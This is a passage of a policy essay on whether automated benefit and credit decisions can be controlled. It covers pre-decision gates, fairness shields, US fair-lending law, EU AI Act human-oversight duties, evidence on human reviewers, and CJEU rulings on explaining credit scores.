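*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, published in April 2026, offers a rough test of which rules suit a gate. A rule scores well if the harm must be prevented beforehand, a machine can detect the relevant facts, the rule is precise, it needs little social or ethical judgment, mistakes are hard to undo, and a log can show clearly what happened. The paper applies the test to a company's purchasing agent. "Buy only from approved suppliers" and "get a person's approval above €5,000" both score high. "Rank suppliers fairly" scores low, so the paper leaves it to careful design, audits and human review. The paper reports no trial of the test and describes its criteria as heuristic.

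The test is sensible, but it gives conflicting results for the rule that matters most to Ruth. She could lose her home if her money is stopped without good grounds, so there is strong reason to check the grounds beforehand. But assessing them takes judgment, which is a strong reason not to leave the check to a program. Under the paper's default, ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person.

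Legislatures often choose words like "reasonable", "fair" and "proportionate" deliberately, because they can't foresee every case. They leave officials and courts to apply the word once the facts are known, but a gate has to use a test that can be applied before then. If the law requires reasonable notice, 14 days is probably enough for a claimant who opens her post and has her payslips to hand, but too short for someone who spends those two weeks in hospital. A gate that checked only for 14 days' notice would let the agency suspend both claims.

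The office could play safe by making the agency wait 60 days in every case. This would protect nearly everyone who needs more time, but it would also block many suspensions that the law allows. If the agency suspends 200 claims of £100 a week, the extra 46 days would cost it at most

200 × £100 × 46 / 7 ≈ £131,000

for each week's suspensions. The true cost would be lower, because some of those claimants would turn out to be entitled to the money. Exceptions for illness or bereavement would be cheaper, but the gate can apply them only if somebody has told the agency that the claimant is ill or bereaved.

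A language model could assess each case instead. It would always produce an answer, and a current model would probably apply "reasonable" better than a program that counts days. But the rule enforced would then be "suspend only if the model approves", and the model, like the agency, would lack the information that the claimant was in hospital.

A gate can do more with an open-ended standard if a person applies the standard. The law could set 14 days as the normal period, let claimants ask for longer, and forbid any suspension while a request is pending. A program can enforce all of that because it only has to check whether a request is pending. A person would still decide whether Ruth's reasons are good enough, but she would keep getting her money until then. Dishonest claimants would ask for more time too, so the agency would have to answer quickly.

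## Whether fairness between groups can be enforced one decision at a time

Ruth Hale's file can't show whether her agency suspends foreigners more readily than British claimants, so a check on single decisions can account for such a pattern only if it keeps running totals. Computer scientists have recently built programs that do this and overturn a decision when the totals become too uneven.

### Three claims about fairness

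Suppose a lender approves 20 of 50 women and 27 of 50 men, a gap of 14 percentage points. A critic who calls this unfair could mean any of three things:

- This run of decisions is unbalanced. Anyone with the record can check that.
- The lender's rule is unbalanced, so it would favour men if the lender went on using it indefinitely. Nobody can observe that directly, and people can only estimate it.
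- The lender would have approved a particular woman if she had been a man. This compares her case with one that never happened.

A gap between women and men in one run of decisions is weak evidence of a gap in the lender's rule. Even if the lender decided each application by tossing a fair coin, about 19% of such runs would show a gap of 14 points or more. Estimating the rule's true gap to within two points, with 95% confidence, would take decisions on about 4,800 women and 4,800 men, and the lender may well retrain the model before reaching that many.

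The claim about the particular woman is even harder to check. An auditor could change "female" to "male" in her file and run the model again, but this tests only whether the model uses that entry. A man with her background might also have had a different job, salary and borrowing history, and somebody has to decide which of these to change.

A balanced run of decisions doesn't show that the lender treated each applicant fairly. The lender could refuse a good applicant because she is a woman, then approve a weaker woman to even up the numbers. Of the two, only balance is fully visible in the record, so it is the only one a gate can guarantee.

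### How a fairness shield works

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a program, called a shield, that monitors a series of decisions and overturns some of them to keep a measure of group fairness within set limits. The shield receives the applicant's group, the model's recommendation and a cost for overturning it, then makes the final decision. It doesn't receive the applicant's income or credit history, and it doesn't require any knowledge of how the model works.

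Somebody first chooses a limit for the gap, say 10 points, and a horizon, say 100 applications. The shield has to bring the gap within the limit by the end of every possible run, while keeping the expected cost of its interventions as low as possible. It finds the cheapest way by dynamic programming, which means working backwards from the end. After the last decision, the remaining cost *V* is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it isn't. At every earlier point,

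*V*(totals) = average over possible next applicants of min{*V*(totals if the shield agrees), *c* + *V*(totals if it overturns)}

where *c* is the cost of overturning that recommendation.

Suppose the lender has approved 25 of 50 men and 19 of 49 women, the last applicant is a woman, and the model recommends refusing her. Refusing her would leave the approval rate for women at 38%, 12 points below the rate for men. Approving her would raise it to 40%, which meets the 10-point limit exactly, so the shield approves her. If the lender had approved only 18 of the 49 women, neither decision would meet the limit. The shield has to intervene earlier in the run to prevent that situation.

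The program only needs four totals: how many women and men have applied, and how many of each the lender has approved. The computation took about a second for a run of 100 decisions. A bad forecast of who will apply makes the interventions more disruptive than necessary but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

The researchers tested shields on standard datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing. Without a shield, the models broke the limit on the gap in approval rates in 44% of cases. The figure was 65% under equal opportunity, a measure that compares approval rates only among people who deserved approval, such as borrowers who would have repaid. With a shield, no run ended outside the limits.

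The loss of accuracy is more informative than that perfect score, because a lender that refuses everybody also has a gap of zero. With the gap in approval rates limited to 10 points, the average loss stayed below 9%. Under equal opportunity, it exceeded 50% on the German credit data regardless of how the researchers had trained the model, and a lender could hardly use a shield that reduced accuracy that much.

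Equal opportunity has another problem in lending, because the shield must be told afterwards which applicants deserved approval. The test data included this for every applicant, but a real lender finds out whether someone repays only by lending to them.

### Fair quarters can add up to an unfair year

Regulators usually check fairness at intervals, so a lender might restart its shield every quarter. Cano and colleagues show why this can fail. In a version of their example with 100 applicants a quarter, every quarter is perfectly balanced:

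| Period | Women approved | Men approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0 of 99 | 0 of 1 | 0 points |
| Second quarter | 1 of 1 | 99 of 99 | 0 points |
| Both together | 1 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 98 points |

The example is extreme, but smaller differences in when each group applies can also push the combined gap over the limit. One remedy is to keep both groups' approval rates inside the same narrow band every quarter, since each group's combined rate will then fall inside that band too. Another is to recompute the shield each quarter from the whole history.

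In tests with ten periods of 50 decisions, restarting the same shield kept the gap in approval rates within the limit in 96% of runs. The band did so in 83% of runs, and recomputing the shield did so in all of them. The band did worst largely because its shield stops intervening when too few people from one group apply.

### How the last hundred decisions affect the next one

Planning to a horizon is fairly sophisticated. A simpler shield waits until the next decision would break the limit. Suppose a lender must approve at least 40% of applicants from some group, and has approved 40 of the first 100. The model recommends refusing the next person. That would take the rate to

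40/101 ≈ 39.6%

which is below the floor, so the shield approves her. If the lender had approved 41 of the first 100, a refusal would have left the rate at 41/101, or 40.6%, and she would have gone without the loan. Her own application is the same in both cases. Her result depends on what happened to a hundred strangers. The person behind her could submit an identical application and get a refusal, because 41/102 is still above 40%.

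The arithmetic comes from Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, where the decisions are about which of two companies' adverts to show. They object that the simple shield acts too abruptly. Their energy shield overturns decisions at random, with a probability that grows as the approval rate moves away from a chosen point, the pivot. If too few people have been approved, the shield lets every new approval stand and overturns some refusals.

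Two of the functions they tested, one gentle and one steep, give these chances of overturning a refusal when the pivot is 50%:

| Approval rate so far | Simple shield with a 40% floor | Gentle: 4(*x* − 0.5)² | Steep: 1 − e^(−128(*x* − 0.5)²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 1% | 27% |
| 40% | 100% | 4% | 72% |
| 35% | 100% | 9% | 94% |

With the steep function, applicant 101 would have a 72% chance of having her refusal overturned. One more approval among the first hundred applicants would reduce that chance to 65%, whereas under the simple shield it would have lost her the loan. The effect is smaller, but her outcome still depends on decisions about a hundred strangers, and now also on a random draw.

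### What energy shields guarantee

In the long run, the approval rate settles at a point between the model's own rate and the pivot. If a model approves a share *p* of applicants and the target *m* is higher, the shield has to overturn refusals at the target with probability

(*m* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

If a model approves 30% and the target is 50%, the shield has to overturn 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, of the model's refusals. It therefore ends up overturning 20% of all decisions, however gently it begins. The pivot has to be above 50%, because the shield stops intervening when the approval rate reaches the pivot.

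The short-term guarantee is weaker. Cano and colleagues prove that after *t* decisions the chance of the rate being outside a band from *L* to *U* is at most

e^(−*t*(*L* − *m*)²/32) + e^(−*t*(*U* − *m*)²/32)

With a band from 40% to 60% and a target of 50%, the formula's upper bound on the chance of failure stays above 100% until about 2,200 decisions, so it guarantees nothing before then. The bound falls below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions. Bounding the gap between two groups takes at least ten times as many decisions if one group makes up a tenth of applicants. The theorem also covers only models whose own rate is already inside the band. The researchers call their bound conservative, use exact calculations for the early decisions when designing a shield, and get much better results in simulations. But a small lender might never make enough decisions for the general guarantee to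 be useful.

The proofs also assume that the model approves each group at a fixed rate. The shield can estimate an unknown rate as it runs, but if the rate keeps changing, the shield can't guarantee that it will reach a target. It can still keep the long-run approval rate within limits, whatever the model does. The limits given by the researchers' formula are 25% and 75% for the gentle function in the table, and roughly 43% and 57% for the steep one.

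They compared energy shields with two of the earlier designs on runs of 500 people from three standard datasets:

| Shield | Average gap at the end | Decisions overturned, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.6 points | 25 |
| Restarted each period | 3.6 points | 24 |
| Recomputed each period | 7.2 points | 6 |

The energy shield finished with the smallest gap, but it also had a stricter target. The researchers allowed all three shields a gap of 15 points and set a long-run target of 7.5 for the energy shield alone. Recomputing met the 15-point limit with a quarter as many interventions as the energy shield. Which shield is better depends on how much the people whose decisions it overturns value a smaller gap.

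### The people whose results change

The woman who gets a loan because of the last hundred decisions probably won't object, but a shield that compares two groups can also close the gap between them by refusing people whom the model would have approved. When an approval would widen the gap, the two-group energy shield overturns it with the same probability as it would overturn a refusal.

This would be indefensible in welfare. Suppose Ruth is British and the model has cleared her, but her agency has suspended too many foreigners. A shield that treats both errors alike could balance the figures by suspending Ruth, who would lose her rent money because the agency had wronged somebody else. A shield for benefits should therefore only be able to lift suspensions.

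A lender could likewise use a shield that only overturns refusals. Some of the extra borrowers might then default, which would hurt both them and the lender. An outside office that ran such a shield would also need the power to make a bank lend, which is much greater than the power to withhold a signature.

Even a shield that only helps people uses group membership to decide whom to help. A man with the same finances as the woman at the front of the queue could fairly object that she got a loan and he didn't because of their sex.

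If the model underrates women, some of its refusals are mistakes, and the shield corrects a few of them. One could argue that he therefore had no right to the model's recommendation in the first place, but this is not convincing, because the shield receives no information about anybody's finances and cannot tell which refusals were mistakes. Setting a higher cost for overriding confident recommendations would steer it towards borderline cases, which seems sensible. In their 2024 experiments, though, Cano and colleagues gave every intervention the same cost and left varying costs for later work.

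### What American lending law allows

In American law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral harms one group more than another. Where the law recognises disparate impact, a lender that can't justify such a policy can be liable even if it didn't mean to discriminate.

Shields can conflict with the rule against disparate treatment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all kinds of credit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements it through Regulation B. Under the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, disparate treatment is illegal even when the lender does not consciously intend to discriminate. A credit-scoring system may use age under certain conditions, but no other protected trait. A shield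 that overturned refusals because the applicants were women would almost certainly break these rules.

Using neighbourhood instead of race wouldn't help, because the interpretation also forbids lenders from using neutral criteria as proxies to favour a group. As an exception, lenders may favour applicants aged 62 or over, so a shield that helped only them might be legal.

Until this year, a lender worried about disparate impact had a reason to want something like a shield. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the credit act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule also stopped lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes, which had been the obvious legal way to help a group directly. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes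 Major Regulation B Overhaul*, this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulator had denied such liability, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

The new rule took effect on 21 July. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations had sued in May, but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continued. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will run until 12 January 2027, and expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association, represented by the National Consumer Law Center, filed a second lawsuit on 29 October. The Center's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), cites evidence that lenders still turn down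 mortgage applicants of colour more often than white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size.

The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans. In 2015 the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the act allows disparate-impact claims (Consumer Finance Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule*, 2026). In January the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules because it wants courts to decide such questions, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). Removing the rules would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision.

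Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September, arguing that the safest way for lenders to comply is to take race into account, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). It also says challengers to a lender's policy could rely on broad national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants. No judge has ruled yet.

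The association's worry applies fairly well to a shield, which changes individual results by group until the numbers balance. But disparate-impact law doesn't require such changes. A lender can also comply by justifying its policy or by adopting one that does less harm, for example by dropping an income requirement that predicts little about repayment. The new policy then applies to every applicant, regardless of how many women or men applied that morning.

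An outside office could force that kind of change by keeping running totals of approvals in each group. If the gap in approval rates grew larger than chance would plausibly produce, the office could block further automated refusals until the lender justified or replaced its rule. With 1,000 applicants in each group and approval rates near 50%, a threshold of about 4.4 percentage points would give a false alarm 5% of the time in a single check. The threshold would have to be higher if the office checked every day. Blocking refusals would protect later applicants without sorting them by group, but the people whose refusals set off the alarm would already have gone without a loan.

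## Whether a human reviewer can stop a wrong decision in time

Somebody could find out where Ruth Hale spent the spring by phoning her. Running totals can't show that, though they might show that her agency suspends too many foreigners. If a reviewer opened her file on Wednesday, saw recent payslips from a shop in Leeds and cancelled the suspension, Ruth would get her money on Friday and might never know anything had gone wrong.

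Most laws on automated decisions rely on a person like this. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American policy too. It is attractive because a person, unlike a gate, can judge whether an excuse is reasonable. But it only works if reviewers notice mistakes and act on them before Friday.

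### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out in some detail what a reviewer must be able to do. It covers high-risk systems, which include software that public bodies use to grant or withdraw benefits and software that scores people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, whoever builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

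- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what software recommends
- interpret its results correctly
- disregard, override or reverse any result
- bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

None of this requires a reviewer to check any particular decision, or delays a decision until a reviewer has checked it. An agency could appoint one well-trained official with a stop button while its software suspended thousands of people. The article sets no number of reviewers, but oversight has to match the system's risks, so a court might decide that one official was too few.

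The EU AI Act does bar operators of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick a face out of a crowd, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds little if both people simply trust what the system shows them. National or EU law can lift the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, who are probably the most likely users of such systems.

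Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that build systems and the organisations that use them. The builder has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias. But the organisation using the system sets their workload, and a warning in the manual won't slow down a reviewer who has 200 files left to finish by lunchtime.

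An inspector would also find it hard to tell whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with human oversight requirements. An inspector can test the stop button by pressing it, but to find out whether reviewers override wrong results, somebody has to give them wrong results and count how many they override.

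These duties don't apply yet. The original date for benefits and credit systems was 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### What makes a review meaningful

Until then, people in the EU depend mainly on the GDPR's restriction on decisions made solely by software. An operator can escape that restriction by putting a person into the process, so regulators had to specify what that person must do. Their 2017 guidelines require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The test in British law is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and operators must consider how far the decision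 relied on profiling.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) calls the time before a result takes effect the critical window for stopping harm. It defines a meaningful review as one that improves decisions instead of being a formality. It also says people often wrongly assume that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises the system.

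In Britain, the safeguards in Article 22C also do not apply after a meaningful review, so the agency has a reason to give its reviewers just enough to do for the review to count.

Huq argues that the *Tameside* duty of reasonable inquiry still applies, and that the more officials rely on software, the more they have to find out about it. If the official who signs Ruth's suspension has only a score of 0.83, she should know whether anyone has tested the model and how often it is wrong.

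Paul Craig, an administrative lawyer whom Huq discusses, doubts that the existing standard for judicial review of AI-assisted decisions is enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq would keep the existing standard because courts can already strike down a decision when the official lacked information so central that deciding without it was irrational, and a model's error rate becomes central once an official relies on its score.

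If courts accept this, an agency could probably satisfy the duty with one good test report for all its reviewers. Ruth's reviewer might learn from the report that one in six people with Ruth's score is honest, but she couldn't learn from it whether Ruth is one of them.

### Too few overrides, and too many

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies of this kind. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green concluded from earlier research that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because human sign-off makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and helps agencies and vendors avoid blame.

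Poland's former system for profiling the unemployed is a good example of what worries him. From 2014, a program used 24 pieces of information to sort jobseekers into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. About 30% went into the third group, which in practice got very little. Clerks could reject the program's choice, but early statistics suggest they did so in just under 1% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

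The low override rate doesn't by itself show that human review failed, because a very accurate program would need few overrides. But 80% of local job centres said the system should change, and the national audit office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. If 10% of the profiles were wrong, the clerks could have corrected at most a tenth of the errors, even if they never overrode a correct profile.

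Clerks mostly lacked time to consider the decisions, and they feared trouble with supervisors if anyone later questioned an override. These conditions may have mattered more than automation bias. *How context matters* (2025) argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected such conditions. The government scrapped the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have decided which data the system used.

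Reviewers can also override decisions too often. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In Italy and Germany, 528 people added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train programs that predicted how "applicants" for jobs and loans would perform. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly, while a "fair" version used neither characteristic.

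In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third got no advice, a third got advice from the fair program and a third got advice from the generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on its program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both programs equally often. When they decided without a program, they had favoured women and Germans. With the generic program, they discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair program, the gender gap disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained.

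Yet even when a program graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice.

Only a few euros were at stake, so a loan officer may take more care over a real mortgage. But the warning about discrimination is much like what Article 14 relies on, and the professionals who received it followed the generic program as often as others followed the fair one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own account of the work, calls for more than human checks.

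An override rate is therefore a poor measure of a review's quality, which depends on whether the reviewer overrides wrong results more often than right ones. Polish clerks overrode about 1% of results and the professionals in the experiment overrode nearly half, but neither group seems to have been much of a safeguard.

### Allegheny County's faulty scores

A software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers measure something close to that. Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff decide which calls to "screen in", meaning a social worker visits the family. Since August 2016, a program has given staff a score from 1 to 20 for the children's risk. The highest-risk cases also get a "mandatory screen-in" label, which staff can override only with a supervisor's approval.

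For a while, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017, excluding those the law required staff to investigate.

Staff were best at noticing when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others. When a family should have had the mandatory label, staff were about equally likely to screen it in regardless of the displayed score, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

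They were worse at catching the kind of error that matters to Ruth. They screened in 66% of all families with a mandatory label and 57% of those given the label by mistake. So they overrode 34% of the labels overall, 43% of the wrong ones, and somewhat less than 34% of the right ones. That is better than chance, but a social worker still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families. Some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons, because "wrong" here means only that the model's own corrected score was below the cutoff.

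The hotline staff had advantages that many reviewers lack. They heard the call, had the access and time to look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these advantages, and wondered whether people hired later would do as well. The program also gave no reasons for its scores, so the staff didn't have to resist a persuasive argument for a wrong score, which a current language model could write.

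Overrides can introduce bias as well as remove it. Kentucky judges setting bail overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, according to a study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, who saw no such pattern in Allegheny.

Newer evidence would help, since both the programs and the staff have changed. But Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study hiring, report that few experiments have yet compared the fairness of people, AI, and the two together.

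### How many reviewers an agency needs

Reviewers need time, and it is easy to work out how much. If *D* decisions arrive each day, a review takes *m* minutes and a reviewer has *h* minutes a day for reading files, then

reviewers needed = *D* × *m* / *h*

Suppose Ruth's agency proposes 50,000 suspensions on a Monday and wants a person to read each one before Friday. That is 12,500 a day. Twelve reviewers, each working six hours a day, could give each file about 21 seconds.

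| Suspensions to review in four days | Minutes for each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2 | 70 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 348 |
| 50,000 | 30 | 1,042 |
| 200 | 30 | 5 |

An agency that suspends 200 people a week can easily review each case properly. Even Michigan could have reviewed its 48,000 automated fraud accusations, since about 18 people working for a year could have spent half an hour on each.

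Suppose that a reviewer costs £30 an hour, so half an hour costs £15. If one suspension in ten is wrong and she catches half of the wrong ones, the agency pays

£15 / (0.1 × 0.5) = £300

for each wrong suspension she prevents. That seems cheap compared with an eviction. But the eviction is not in the agency's budget, and the reviewer's salary is, so managers will be tempted to cut the minutes. Studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite suggest that people under time pressure rely more on software. Halving the minutes could therefore more than halve the value of the review.

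What happens to files that nobody has read by Friday also matters. At ten minutes per file, a dozen reviewers would finish 1,728 of the 50,000. If unread suspensions go ahead, the other 97% of claimants lose their money without a review. If unread suspensions have to wait, those claimants get paid, and the agency has a strong reason to hire more reviewers or propose fewer suspensions.

### Reading a sample, or only the doubtful cases

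An agency that can't read every file could read a random sample, but correcting only the sampled files would miss most of the errors. If 5,000 of the 50,000 suspensions were wrong, a 5% sample would contain about 250 of them, and the other 4,750 would go ahead.

A sample does much more to prevent wrong suspensions if the whole batch has to wait for the result. The dozen reviewers can read 400 files on Monday. If a tenth of the suspensions are wrong, their estimate of the error rate will usually be within three percentage points of the truth. An outside office could then hold back all 50,000 suspensions until the agency found the cause, which would protect Ruth even if no reviewer had read her file.

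Rare faults could still get through. Suppose that a mistake in one airline's records affects 100 of the 50,000 people. The chance that none of them is in the sample is

(1 − 100/50,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

Even if one of them did turn up, the reviewers would probably correct that file and release the rest.

Sending only doubtful cases to reviewers uses their time differently. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argues from a study of lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases. The agency might let suspensions go ahead automatically at scores of 0.95 or more and have people review the rest. Say that 20,000 of the 50,000 files fall below 0.95, with an average score of 0.87, and the other 30,000 average 0.97. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the honest claimants number

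20,000 × 0.13 = 2,600 below 0.95, and 30,000 × 0.03 = 900 above it

The reviewers would see 74% of the mistakes by reading 40% of the files. At ten minutes a file, the agency would need 139 reviewers instead of 348. They would check Ruth, with her 0.83, but 900 honest people would lose their money without a review.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum that recommends an open-source tool for this purpose, also proposes considering how uncertain each score is. A risk score of 0.4 is fairly informative if the plausible range is 0.35 to 0.45, but much less so if it is 0.15 to 0.85. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the proposal in the comments, compares it to how banks score every transaction and send a small fraction to staff.

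This works for payments partly because banks soon hear from customers about the fraud they missed. It works badly when wrong data produce a confident score. The underestimated families in Allegheny had unremarkable scores because the program had read zeros where records were missing. Staff noticed these families because they handled every call, and a rule that sent them only high or uncertain scores would have hidden many of the families. The *TechDispatch* likewise calls it a mistake to assume that systems will hand over to people when something unusual happens.

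An agency could combine the two methods by having reviewers read the doubtful cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The sample would show whether the agency could trust the scores.

### When a reviewer's refusal counts

A reviewer can bind a decision if it can't take effect without her agreement, she has the time and the original records to check it, and she is willing to refuse. The Polish clerks could refuse, but they risked trouble if they overrode the computer and not if they accepted its answer. In Allegheny, overriding was also harder because it required a supervisor's approval, yet staff overrode a third of the mandatory labels. How supervisors respond to requests evidently matters more than whether their approval is required.

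Reviewers' loyalty to their employer is another obstacle. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals from their experiment. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their company and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When its interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

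A reviewer employed by the agency constrains the software more than she constrains the agency, because her managers can double her workload or move her review to after the payment run, as HMRC did with its payroll check. To constrain the agency, she needs a different employer and a rule, which the agency's managers can't change, that no suspension takes effect without her signature.

Even then, she can only decide the cases in front of her. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes an "oversight fallacy", in which a person checks results at the end of a process after somebody else made the important choices much earlier. Ruth's reviewer can establish that Ruth was in Leeds, but she can't change the threshold a manager set. Santoro wants legislatures and agencies to limit such choices before they buy a system. Such limits are sensible, but they would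 not have caught the zeros in Allegheny's database.

Some of the incentive problems have fairly simple remedies. The agency could require a written reason for approving a suspension as well as for refusing one, so that approval is no longer the quicker option. It could hide the score until the reviewer has reached her own view. The DWP partly does this for benefit advances, where staff don't know which cases the model selected.

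The agency could also add invented files to the queue without telling reviewers, some of them with known errors. If reviewers overturned 80 of 100 wrong suspensions and 5 of 100 correct ones, the agency would have good evidence that the review worked. If they overturned 3 of each, they would be approving nearly every suspension, whether or not it was correct. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their human oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. It would be reasonable to ask for a test with planted files, provided that someone outside the agency chose them.

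## Credit and whether explanations give control over decisions

In lending, the law relies less on human reviewers than on letting refused applicants find out the reasons afterward. The reasons come too late to bind that decision, but they could affect later ones. Applicants might use the reasons to get a loan next time, regulators might use them to find unlawful patterns, and lenders might avoid models whose results they can't explain.

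### Which firm knows what

Suppose Ruth Hale, now behind with her rent, asks a bank for a loan. The bank takes her income from the application and buys a score from a credit bureau, a company that holds records of people's debts and the formula that turns them into a score. The bank chooses the cutoff and any extra rules. If Ruth asks why she can't have the loan, the bank can truthfully say that her score was too low and that it doesn't know why, while the bureau can truthfully say that it didn't refuse her the loan.

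A German lender refused a loan to a woman whom court papers call OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, withheld the factors and their weights. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. She complained to the data protection commissioner in Hesse, who took no action against SCHUFA, and her appeal eventually reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

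In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the lender draws strongly on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this was the less certain part of the case, since a score could also be seen as mere preparation for the bank's decision. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. They also recognized that if the score were only preparation, OQ would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision to explain and the lender generally wouldn't have the information.

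Besides creating a duty to explain, the ruling means that a bureau needs a legal basis before it produces a score of this kind, because Article 22 is a prohibition. But whether the prohibition applies depends on how lenders use the score, which the bureau doesn't control. If a bank also gives real weight to savings and income, the same score may fall outside the article. OQ waited more than five years from her complaint to the ruling, and by then SCHUFA said it had already erased the score in dispute.

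### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit and so wasn't the reason for the refusal.

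An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, then concluded that the company had told CK enough, although the company had told her nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a woman whose credit had been profiled automatically was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the decision even if its system is complex. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

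Austrian law had generally let companies refuse access when it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected that rule. A company that claims secrecy must now give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it the person requesting access may see.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive far more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months on either side of hers. She could then have checked whether the company was telling the truth. A counterfactual explanation is much easier to read, but CK would have had nothing to check it against, and this company had already sent her one score that didn't match its own profile of her.

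### What followed in Austria

The ruling had quick effects. Within two weeks the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for credit agencies about it. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that in May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court gave another agency four weeks to explain its scoring. That agency had denied making any automated decisions. The scores it had sold to companies came to light only during the proceedings, which began with a complaint in 2018.

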